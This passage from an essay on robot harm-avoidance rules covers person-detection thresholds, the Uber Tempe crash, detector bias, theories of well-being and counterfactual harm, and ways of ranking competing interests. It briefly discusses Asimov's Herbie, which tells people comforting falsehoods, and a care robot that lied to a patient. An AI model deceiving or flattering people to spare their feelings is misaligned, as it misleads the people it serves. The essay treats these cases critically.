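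Real robots usually have only an estimate of the probability that a person is present, so their designers must choose how high it has to be before the robot applies the rule about humans. Decision theory offers a simple way to set this threshold.

Let *p* be the probability that an object is a person. If the robot treats the object as a person and is wrong, it has raised a false alarm, at a cost of *C_false*: it stopped or went round for nothing. If it treats the object as a thing and is wrong, it has missed a person, at a cost of *C_miss*. Suppose that being right costs nothing. Then the expected costs are:

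- treat it as a person: (1 − *p*) × *C_false*
- treat it as a thing: *p* × *C_miss*

Treating it as a person is cheaper when *p* × *C_miss* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C_false*. Rearranging gives the rule:

treat it as a person when *p* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*)

If missing a person is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.001, so the robot should give way to anything with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a person. That doesn't sound excessive given what is at stake.

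But it also makes the robot very hesitant. Suppose the robot has five ordinary objects in view and judges each one ten times a second, which makes 50 judgements a second. If one judgement in a thousand wrongly comes out above the threshold, the robot will halt every 20 seconds on average, or 1,440 times in an eight-hour shift. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by combining several camera images before each decision, but the robot then reacts later to a real person.

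By the formula's logic, some of these halts are worthwhile. Among a thousand objects that each have a 0.001 chance of being a person, we should expect one person, and under the formula 999 needless halts are as bad as one miss. But the calculation is only right if the probabilities are accurate, and a recognition program's confidence score of 0.001 doesn't necessarily mean one chance in a thousand. The thousandth halt must also be no worse than the first. In a care home, repeated halts would keep residents waiting for their medication, and somebody would probably switch the robot off long before the thousandth.

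Tests on real detectors show how much the threshold matters. For *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight programs on street images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. One program, ALFNet, missed 7% of the pedestrians with no minimum score and 61% with a minimum of 0.75. A better program, Cascade R-CNN, went from missing 1% to missing 11%.

The 7% and 1% of pedestrians were missed even at a threshold of zero, because the program had not drawn an acceptable box around them at any score. Setting a cautiously low threshold therefore cannot protect them.

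Now consider the blanket. Suppose the robot gives a 3% chance that the woman from room 12 is underneath. That is thirty times the threshold, so it should treat the shape as a person. It also has another option, which is to stop and look more closely, or ask aloud whether anyone is there. If this costs 0.1 and settles the matter, the expected costs are:

| What the robot does | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
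| Drives over the blanket | 0.03 × 999 ≈ 30 |
| Treats it as a person and waits for a nurse | 0.97 × 1 ≈ 1 |
| Stops and looks | 0.1 |

In an empty corridor, then, the robot should look. But in this corridor a four-year-old is also running towards two mugs of hot coffee, and there may be no time to look. Suppose treating the blanket as a person now means giving up the only swerve that would save the child from a scald, and the designers rate the harm of the scald at 200. *C_false* rises from 1 to 200, and the threshold rises to 200/1,199, or about 0.17. The robot still estimates a 3% chance that somebody is under the blanket, but this is now below the threshold, so it drives over the blanket.

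That may or may not be the right choice, but the designers made it when they chose their numbers. If they had an empty corridor in mind, they made it without considering it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own self-driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the recorded data that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

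| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
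| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The wrong label mattered, even though Uber's car was supposed to avoid vehicles and bicycles as well as people, because the system used the label to predict where she would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the classification changed, the system also discarded the record of where the object had been. As a result, although she was walking steadily across the road, it kept treating her as something that had just appeared.

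Even a correct label might not have been enough. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final accident report explains that the system could identify pedestrians away from crossings, though some readers had taken the earlier statement to mean it could not. However, it did not assign those pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing only from their movements, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

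Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians in the road. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its drivers had occasionally reported people crossing there, and it had trained the drivers to expect them.

The system's actions in the last 1.2 seconds before the crash illustrate the trade-off in the formula. When it finally recognised an emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the car was supposed to check the hazard or the human driver was supposed to take over, but the driver was watching a television programme on her phone. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at about 39 miles per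 hour.

Needless braking can also hurt people. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the records don't show how many of those followed a false alarm. But a delay meant to reduce the harm from false alarms made it far more dangerous to miss a person, and the only safeguard left was a driver whom Uber rarely checked on. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also found that drugs may have impaired the pedestrian's judgement.

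Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the system identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. The delay seems to have done little to prevent them, at least at that speed.

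### Whom the detectors miss

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested the 24 pedestrian detectors that performed best on a standard benchmark and found that all of them missed children more often than adults.

Later programs had the same fault. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight neural-network detectors on street images in which people had labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children. On average, the detectors missed 24% of the adults and 44% of the children. At night, they missed 38% of the adults and 63% of the children.

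The gap is probably due to size, since a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance and detectors have trouble with small figures. It can still cause harm, because a car will typically detect a child later than an adult. The whole collection included only 591 children, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but there is little doubt about the direction of the gap. It was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set.

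Better detectors did not close the gap between adults and children. The weakest of the eight, PRNet, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. One of the strongest, Faster RCNN, missed only 5% of adults but still missed 26% of children, so a child was about five times as likely as an adult to go unnoticed. Anyone comparing only the two programs' overall scores would see a large improvement and might not notice that adults had benefited more than children.

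The evidence on skin colour is much less clear. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) sorted pedestrians by skin tone, using a scale from dermatology, and found that detectors did worse on people with darker skin. A larger gap became widely known in 2023, when a King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reported that detection accuracy was 7.5% higher for light-skinned pedestrians.

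That figure came from the first version of the study by Li and colleagues. In their revised version, the detectors missed 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 30.2% of light-skinned ones. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. These results come from a single American image set with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. The age gap is well established, but a general gap by skin colour is not, so the 7.5% figure should no longer be cited.

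The newest of these studies is about posture rather than age or skin colour. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to miss people with their legs together, people with straight arms, and people seen from the side. People standing still tend to have their legs together, and people crossing the road in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

They also recorded which parts of each body were hidden. Hiding the lower body impaired detection more than hiding the head or shoulders. At medium thresholds, hidden ankles raised ALFNet's miss rate by roughly 30 percentage points, and Cascade R-CNN's by less than 10. These people were in the street, partly hidden by cars or other pedestrians. Someone lying on the floor under a blanket has their whole body hidden and is in a position that rarely appears in street-scene training data.

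All these studies tested research programs on single camera images. A driverless car also has other sensors and can follow an object over time, so it should miss far fewer people than these programs did. But Uber's car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner, and it had the woman in view for more than five seconds before it hit her.

### What the law does with doubt

Soldiers face a related problem when they can't tell whether somebody is a fighter or a civilian. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on civilians. Under Article 50(1), soldiers must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt.

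Under the cost formula, a large enough cost on the other side can outweigh the doubt, as the child's scald did in the corridor, but a presumption does not allow this, at least on its face. If soldiers are in real doubt about a man on a roof, the article protects him however useful it would be to kill him.

The article doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, but it cannot mean any doubt, or soldiers could almost never fire. In the Galić case (2003), about the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, the judges held that soldiers must not attack someone unless the information they have makes it reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption applies only to substantial doubt and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Under that declaration, commanders can give some weight to the harm from a false alarm,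 which here means treating a combatant as a civilian.

The treaty also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. This duty is like stopping to look at the blanket, and it may be the most useful part for robots. Without it, a robot acting on a presumption could get into the habit of avoiding anything unclear without checking what it is.

But a designer can't just copy the article. It applies when someone is obviously a person and the only doubt is whether they are a civilian. A robot often can't tell whether something is a person at all, and it passes thousands of things that are not. If it presumed every cushion was human until proven otherwise, it would again halt every 20 seconds.

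If a robot is to presume that something is human, its designers need to specify what triggers the presumption and what ends it. The trigger might be any covered shape on the floor that is large enough to hide a baby. Ambulance crews already follow a similar rule. In many countries they attempt resuscitation on anyone who seems lifeless, unless they have instructions not to or find one of a few listed signs of death, such as rigor mortis. They don't have to estimate a probability or define death at the roadside.

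Under such a rule, the care-home robot would not drive over the blanket if there were a 3% chance that a person was under it, even to spare the child. Some people will think that too rigid, since the child is certainly there and the woman probably is not. When there is time, the rule is much less demanding, because the robot can stop, speak to the shape and check it with a heat camera. If the shape is warm, the robot continues to treat it as a person and calls a nurse. A cold reading should not end the presumption that the shape is a person, because a thick blanket can hide body heat and the woman from room 12 may have died there.

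## Which human interests should a rule protect, and what counts as harming them?

Suppose the robot gets through the corridor and brings the heart tablets to the woman who should take them. She is clearly human. She says she doesn't want the tablets because they make her feel sick, but without them she is more likely to have a stroke. A rule that forbids the robot to harm her has to specify whether it would harm her by taking the tablets away or by pressing her to swallow them.

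### Three accounts of what is good for her

The answer depends partly on what makes a person's life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists.

Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. Jeremy Bentham measured both by their duration and intensity. A robot built on this view would compare the woman's sickness with the suffering a stroke would probably cause her. If the stroke would cause more suffering, the robot could crush the tablets into her jam. If she never found out, the deception itself would cause her no unpleasant feeling, so a hedonist could not count it as a loss to her.

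Robert Nozick's "experience machine" suggests that people's interests include more than pleasure. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would believe they were real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. Hedonists can reply that our distrust of the machine is a useful habit, since people usually get more pleasure when they don't aim at it directly.

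Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better the more they get what they want. If only her present desires count, the robot should take the tablets away. But she may also want to dance at her granddaughter's wedding in June, and many desire theorists give extra weight to desires about the course of a whole life. Others count only the desires she would have if she knew all the facts, and she may have confused these tablets with the sleeping pills she gave up last year. Even then, according to the encyclopedia, fulfilling a desire can benefit her only if she actually has it. The robot should therefore explain what the tablets are for, rather than act on what she would want if she understood. Hiding them in the jam would frustrate her desire to refuse them, even if she never found out.

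Economists adopted desire theories largely because people's choices reveal their preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. Engineers have the same reason to favor these theories. But people sometimes want things that seem to do them no good. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician whose overriding desire is to count blades of grass, and philosophers still disagree about whether counting grass could be the best life for her.

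On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If health is on the list, the woman has a reason to take the tablets even if she never wants them. If running her own life is also on the list, she loses something when anyone overrides her. The designer would then have to decide which of the two matters more, a problem discussed in the next section.

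A list is probably the most practical of the three for someone writing a rule, because a robot can check for a fall or an open bathroom door more easily than it can measure happiness. Critics call such lists elitist, but believing that the tablets are good for her doesn't commit anyone to making her take them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Moor similarly argued that a woman could justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot were competent to choose it.

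The law in many countries takes the same view of medicine. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires carers to presume that an adult can decide for herself, and an unwise choice isn't enough to show that she can't. So the robot should explain, leave her alone and tell a nurse. If she has dementia and cannot follow the explanation, other people must decide in her best interests, which requires some view of what is good for her.

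### How badly people want things

While the robot is in her room, two other residents call it. One man desperately wants help with a matchstick cathedral he has been building for a year. Another has drunk nothing since yesterday but only mildly wants a glass of water. A robot that helped whoever wanted help most would go to the first man, even though the second man's need is more urgent.

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argued against measuring people's claims by the strength of their preferences. His best-known example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although the man wants the monument more than the food, hardly anyone thinks we have at least as much reason to help him build it as to help him eat. We seem to judge urgency by a standard that doesn't depend only on the person's own preferences.

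People who think preferences are what matter find this patronising. They object to his helpers deciding that the monument matters less than dinner when it matters more to him. Scanlon himself conceded that the reasons for an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. If food is more urgent because it is a need, we have to explain what makes something a need. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, proposes that a person needs something when the quality of their life depends on it in a certain way. This would distinguish rent money from a match to light a cigarette, though we still have to judge what makes a life better.

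The argument is persuasive when a robot is deciding whom to help, because otherwise whoever complained loudest would get the most attention. But it doesn't justify interfering with people. The man with the monument has a weak claim on other people's labour, yet he may still skip his own meals. Similarly, the woman with the tablets doesn't have to want very badly to be left alone, since even a mild "no, thank you" counts as a refusal.

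### Worse off than otherwise

After choosing which interests a rule should protect, a designer must still define harm. Under the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

This definition explains why a nurse's injection usually does no overall harm, despite the pain, and why stealing half of a lottery winner's money harms her even though she is still rich. But it fails when something else would have caused the same loss. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Because the cannonball would have killed him anyway, the definition implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

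A rule with this definition would allow a robot to knock over a resident whom a runaway laundry trolley was about to hit just as hard, or anyone who was going to fall anyway.

The definition also covers too much. In another standard example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this definition Batman has harmed him. Most of us would say that Batman only failed to do him a favour.

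### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparison into a formula. They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments, 80% of patients survive.

The difference appears when we ask what would have happened to the same patients without treatment. Assuming that treatment 2 is as likely to kill those who would have recovered as those who would not, the figures for 100 patients are:

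| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would have died | Recovers | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died | Dies | 20 | 10 |
| Would have recovered | Recovers | 50 | 40 |
| Would have recovered | Dies | 0 | 10 |

Treatments 1 and 2 have the same survival rate, but treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, but a program that looked only at survival rates would have no basis for choosing between them.

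Their formula needs a causal model of the situation, a utility *U* (a number for how good each outcome is for the person) and a default action for comparison, here "no treatment". After a particular result, the harm is:

*h* = the sum, over every outcome the default action might have had, of (probability of that outcome, given what actually happened) × max(0, *U* under the default − *U* in fact)

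The "max" sets the harm to zero whenever the person would have been no better off under the default. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2).

To make a program avoid harm, the designer has it maximise *U* − *λh*, where *λ* is the extra weight on harm. With any *λ* above zero, the program picks treatment 1. If an improved treatment 2 cures 85% and kills 15%, it saves five more lives overall per 100 patients than treatment 1, but it kills 7.5 people who would have recovered. The program will choose treatment 2 only if 5 is greater than 7.5*λ*, which means someone has to decide whether *λ* should be below two thirds.

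In a more realistic test, Richens and colleagues applied the formula to a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most on average, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

The weakness is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. An ordinary trial of either treatment would find that 20 in 100 treated patients died, against 50 in 100 untreated ones. Those figures are consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 20 in 100 patients. To know that treatment 1 harms nobody, doctors would have to understand how it works. A robot may be better able than a doctor to judge what would have happened otherwise, at least with physical dangers, because it can often simulate where a person would have walked if the robot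 had stood still.

### The rival account

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. By their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default, which is roughly what they were entitled to expect.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

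The test for causation holds some facts as they actually were while changing the action. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Robin is not harmed by going without golf clubs, because the default is what he had reason to expect, and he had no reason to expect any. Not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States, where he relies on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

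Beckers and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead. It would hit the vehicle in eight seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. If not being hurt is the default, the car has harmed Bob. But of the two options its maker allowed, driving on would have hurt him more, so the car did not "strictly" harm him. Bob replies that the car could also have warned him, and he would have steered clear. If he is right, it did strictly harm him. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options belong in the model, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

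The two teams have criticised each other's work. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and whose patient has a rare, terrible reaction. They object that if following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should then be no treatment. Richens and colleagues also describe an officer who leaves a soldier to drown. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because no one attempts a rescue. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, the officer's decision counts as harming him, which seems wrong.

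Richens and colleagues can also handle cases like Batman's by leaving out part of the chain of events, but the modeller must decide when. They compare a thief who takes one dollar before a worse thief can take two with a man who shoots a prisoner to spare him death by torture. The two cases have identical causal models, yet most people would say that only the thief did harm. "Would it have happened anyway?" and "did you do it?" seem to be separate questions, and a rule may need both. Anthropic's guidance for its AI model Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, lists them as separate considerations.

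For a robot choosing its next move, a default action such as standing still is easier to use, because the planner can simulate it. The other definition seems better suited to an inquiry after an accident. Whichever the designer uses, the default should stay the same throughout a decision. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three options for a tuberculosis patient, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

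| Option | Outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so a doctor who switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones to avoid harm would end up with a more harmful option than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that we should compare average utilities instead, which are equal here. That seems too drastic, since averages cannot distinguish the two treatments in the earlier example. The circular ranking arises because the standard of comparison changes at each step and the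 doctor counts patients without considering how much each one gains or loses. With one fixed default, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives each option a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular.

### "Or, through inaction"

The First Law's clause about inaction compares what a robot does with the most helpful thing it could have done, so everyone it fails to help counts as someone it has harmed. A robot making tea, for example, could nearly always prevent more harm somewhere else. Moor therefore expected such robots to roam the world and block their owners' risky plans.

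Philosophers have debated a similar demand on people. Davis (2024), in *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, distinguishes three views of what we owe distant strangers. On the demanding view, we must give a great deal, even when this harms our own lives and projects. On the moderate view, the duty is limited so that we can still live by our own values. Davis defends a minimalist view, on which we have no duty to give aid unless we have taken one on.

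The limits on a robot have to come from the people around it, who bought it for a purpose or don't want it interfering. The usual argument for moderation doesn't apply to robots, because a robot has no life of its own to protect.

One way to limit the clause is by role. Richens and colleagues contrast a doctor who fails to treat a patient with a passer-by who has no duty of care. The doctor harms the patient because treatment was the default, while the passer-by only fails to help. Likewise, a care robot that fails to bring a resident's tablets harms the resident, but a floor-mopping robot does not harm the resident by failing to bring them. The role should also include dealing with any danger the robot creates. If it puts hot coffee on the floor, for example, it has to keep a child away from it. This duty would also stop Asimov's modified robot from dropping a weight above a man and then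 not catching it.

A robot's role alone is too narrow a basis for its duties, though. If a man collapses in front of a delivery robot, almost everyone would want it to call an ambulance. French and German law require people to help someone in danger when they can do so safely, while English law generally does not. A robot can easily make an emergency call, so designers have little excuse for leaving that duty out.

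Consent also limits the clause. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, and he is an adult in his right mind, we should warn him and let him cross. By that standard, the robot may tell the unsteady man in the corridor that the floor is wet, but it may not take his elbow after he has refused help.

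His refusal covers only his own risk, so the robot may still move the child out of his way. A four-year-old cannot consent to being scalded, even if she wants to keep running. His refusal also isn't permanent. If he falls, the robot should ask again, because he probably doesn't want to be left on the floor just because he wanted to stand up without help.

Designers can also limit the clause by time, so that the robot acts only against harm that is about to happen. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use a thought experiment to explain the danger of acting early. You see a notorious villain beside a railway switch, apparently ready to send a trolley towards some workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. But she has just decided to give up crime, so the shot injures her and saves nobody. In a second version, she is pulling the lever, but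 the switch has rusted solid, so the shot again saves nobody.

Predictions also get less reliable the further ahead they go. If each of ten independent steps has a 90% chance of going as predicted, the whole sequence has only about a 35% chance of doing so. The simulator in Winfield's wheeled robots predicted only ten seconds ahead.

However, a strict time limit would make the robot useless against slow dangers. The heart tablets prevent a stroke that may be months away. It makes more sense to limit what the robot may do than which dangers it may consider. It could mention a distant danger or report it to a nurse, and intervene physically only when harm is seconds away and the person has not chosen to risk it.

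### Harm without injury

In Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing accident produces Herbie, a robot that can read minds. Herbie can detect how much the truth would hurt people, so it obeys the First Law by telling them what they want to hear. It assures the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she secretly loves also loves her. It tells a mathematician that his boss has resigned and chosen him as successor. Both claims are false, and both people are humiliated when they act on them. Calvin takes revenge by showing Herbie that two of her colleagues will be hurt whether or not it answers their question, and its mind breaks down.

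Herbie's first mistake was to look only a few minutes ahead. The HERA model of the care robot that lied to Mr. Smith also left out what would happen if he found out. But suppose Calvin had never learned the truth. A hedonist would say the lie had done her good, but on a desire theory it gave her nothing she wanted, because she wanted the man to love her and the lie only made her believe that he did.

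Counting only physical injuries as harm would avoid Herbie's problem, but it would leave the robot free to terrify or mock residents. If every hurt feeling counted, the robot could never deliver bad news or beat anyone at chess. In negligence cases, English courts generally award compensation for a recognised psychiatric illness but not for distress alone. That threshold is too high for a care home, where a robot that frightened a resident every night would do serious harm long before she became ill.

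Consent also helps a rule deal with emotional harm. Someone who asks for her test results has accepted that they may upset her, so the robot can give them to her or fetch a doctor to explain them. A rule could forbid frightening, humiliating or deceiving people and still allow the distress caused by an honest answer to a question they chose to ask.

Even that rule has hard cases. A woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, though he died ten years ago. If the robot tells her, she grieves as if for the first time, then forgets by the next morning. Her question hardly counts as consent to that grief. Some carers would tell her that he is at work, while others would refuse to lie to her. The robot could instead ask her what he is like. This avoids both lying to her and making her grieve again, but it won't satisfy her if she really wants to know where he is.

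## Can different kinds of interest be put in a fixed order?

A designer may want a robot to protect several interests, such as safety, comfort, privacy and having one's choices respected. The designer then has to decide which take priority when the robot cannot protect them all. Asimov ranked his laws in a fixed order. There are at least three other methods, and they give different answers even in ordinary cases.

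Suppose a care-home robot has an indigestion remedy to deliver and the corridor is busy. If it goes now, there is a 0.0002 chance that it will injure somebody on the way. If it waits for the corridor to clear, the chance falls to 0.0001, but the medicine arrives late and the resident spends an uncomfortable half-hour. The four methods work like this:

- **Strict priority.** The robot compares its options on the highest interest and looks at the next one only to break an exact tie. (This is also known as lexical priority, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.) With safety at the top, the robot waits.
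- **Weighted sum.** Each interest *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the robot picks the option with the lowest total *w₁c₁* + *w₂c₂* + …, where *cᵢ* is the expected loss on that interest. Let lateness cost 1 and an injury cost *w*. Delivering now costs 0.0002*w*, and waiting costs 0.0001*w* + 1. The robot delivers if *w* is below 10,000 and waits if it is above.
- **Risk limit.** The robot rejects any option whose chance of injury exceeds a fixed limit, then chooses freely among the rest. A limit of 0.001 permits both options, so the robot delivers now because that is quicker.
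- **Partial order.** The designer ranks some pairs of interests and leaves others unranked. One option beats another if it does better on something and, wherever it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked interest. If safety and promptness are unranked, neither delivering nor waiting beats the other. The method still rules out a slow detour that carries the 0.0002 risk and also makes the medicine late.

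### When the top interest decides everything

Strict priority works well when the robot knows what each action will do. In practice it has only probabilities, and two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same chance of injury. Since the lower interests only break ties, they almost never affect the decision. If delivering now raised the risk of injury from 0.0001 to 0.00010001, the robot would wait, however uncomfortable the resident was.

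A defender of strict priority can answer that delays affect safety too. If the robot were carrying heart tablets and a delay added more than 0.0001 to the chance of a stroke, it would have to leave at once under strict priority. The defender is right that any sensible version of the rule has to count such effects. But strict priority still gives comfort and privacy no influence, and it makes the robot's behaviour depend on the fourth decimal place of estimates that nobody can make so precisely.

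*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports strict priority, which it describes as a ladder of moral requirements. No amount of a lower good adds up to any amount of a higher one, which is what "non-Archimedean" means. The paper calls such a ladder "substantially more difficult" to apply when outcomes are uncertain, but still workable if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state. That is realistic for a factory machine, which can usually stop safely. Stopping may not be safe for a robot delivering heart tablets, because the patient could be left without them.

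### Can a risk limit save an absolute rule?

The obvious fix is to ignore small risks. Philosophers have examined this idea because absolutists need it. Absolutists hold that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the benefits. If they also forbade every act with some chance of being one of these, they would have to close the criminal courts, since any conviction may punish someone innocent. So they may say the ban applies only when the chance is high enough.

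Frank Jackson and Michael Smith attacked this position in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. He may be trying to kill them, or he may be innocent and not know what he is doing. Suppose, for illustration, that you may shoot if the chance of his innocence is below 5%, and it is 4%. A second skier on another slope threatens ten other people, and the chance that he is innocent is also 4%. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so it seems you may not shoot both.

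The same thing happens to the robot. Each delivery carries a risk of 0.0002, which is acceptable under a limit of 0.001. Five deliveries together carry a risk just under the limit, and a sixth raises the total to about 0.0012. A limit on the whole day's risk would therefore stop the robot after five deliveries, but if the limit applies to each action separately, a designer could make almost any dangerous job meet it by dividing the job into small steps.

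In "Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk" (2010), Michael Huemer extended the argument to every theory that gives one kind of reason infinitely more weight than another. If the weightier reason counts only when we are certain that it applies, it will practically never count. If any chance that it applies is enough, the theory is absurdly demanding. If the theory sets a probability threshold in between, there will be pairs of acts that it permits individually but forbids together.

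Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch had already replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. They argued that an absolutist has no reason to care about the combined 7.8% risk, because a ban on killing the innocent protects each person separately, and each skier can object only to the 4% chance that he himself is innocent. On this view you may shoot both, which removes the contradiction.

This reply seems right where the risks fall on different people, and it suggests that engineers should limit the risk to each person rather than the risk of each action. Six deliveries would then be acceptable if each endangered a different resident, but not if all six endangered the same unsteady man. The designer still has to choose the period over which the limit applies, because small risks add up. At three deliveries a day, each with a 0.0002 chance of hurting him, the robot has about a 20% chance of injuring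 him within a year. A limit for each person also misses the total risk across people. If the robot exposes a thousand people to that 0.0002 risk once each, there is an 18% chance that somebody gets hurt, and a hospital manager would surely want to know that, even though no individual has much to complain about.

### "Runaround" and the use of weights

The robot in Asimov's "Runaround" treats at least two of his laws as weights, although the laws appear to be in a strict order. Two men on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the heat. One of them casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool a few miles away. Speedy was expensive, so the manufacturer gave it an unusually strong Third Law (self-protection), and there is a danger to it near the pool. Hours later the men find Speedy running in a circle around the pool, babbling as if drunk.

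The laws as written could not produce this. An order outranks self-protection, so the robot should walk to the pool even if that destroys it. In the story, though, each law acts like a force. The order pulls with a constant strength *s*, which is small because the man gave it casually. The danger pushes back harder as the robot gets closer, say with strength *k*/*d* at distance *d*. The two balance where *d* = *k*/*s*, and Speedy circles at that distance. When the men throw chemicals near the robot to increase the danger, *k* rises and Speedy retreats farther out. Finally, one of the men risks his life by walking out into the heat. The First Law then outweighs the other two, and Speedy rescues him.

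Circling is a bad choice whatever weights the robot gives to obeying orders and protecting itself, because it exposes the robot to some danger and gets no selenium. Fetching the selenium would have carried out the order, and going home would have kept the robot safe. A planner that compared complete plans would have picked one or the other. Speedy gets stuck because it responds to the balance between the order and the danger at its current position, much as Winfield's wheeled robot dithered between two rescues.

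Strict priority might not have saved the men either. If the danger had destroyed Speedy at the pool, they would have had no robot and no selenium. The real mistake was that nobody told Speedy their lives depended on the errand. If he had known, the First Law would have applied from the start.

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) wanted a strict ranking of principles but ended up with weights. Their imagined hospital robot serves up to three patients and can either answer a request or recharge. Suppose it has enough power to resuscitate the patient beside it, but not to get back to the charger afterwards. If more emergencies are likely later, a program that maximises expected benefit may send the robot to recharge instead. Baum and colleagues thought that people would never trust a robot after seeing it leave, so they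 ranked answering urgent requests above saving power.

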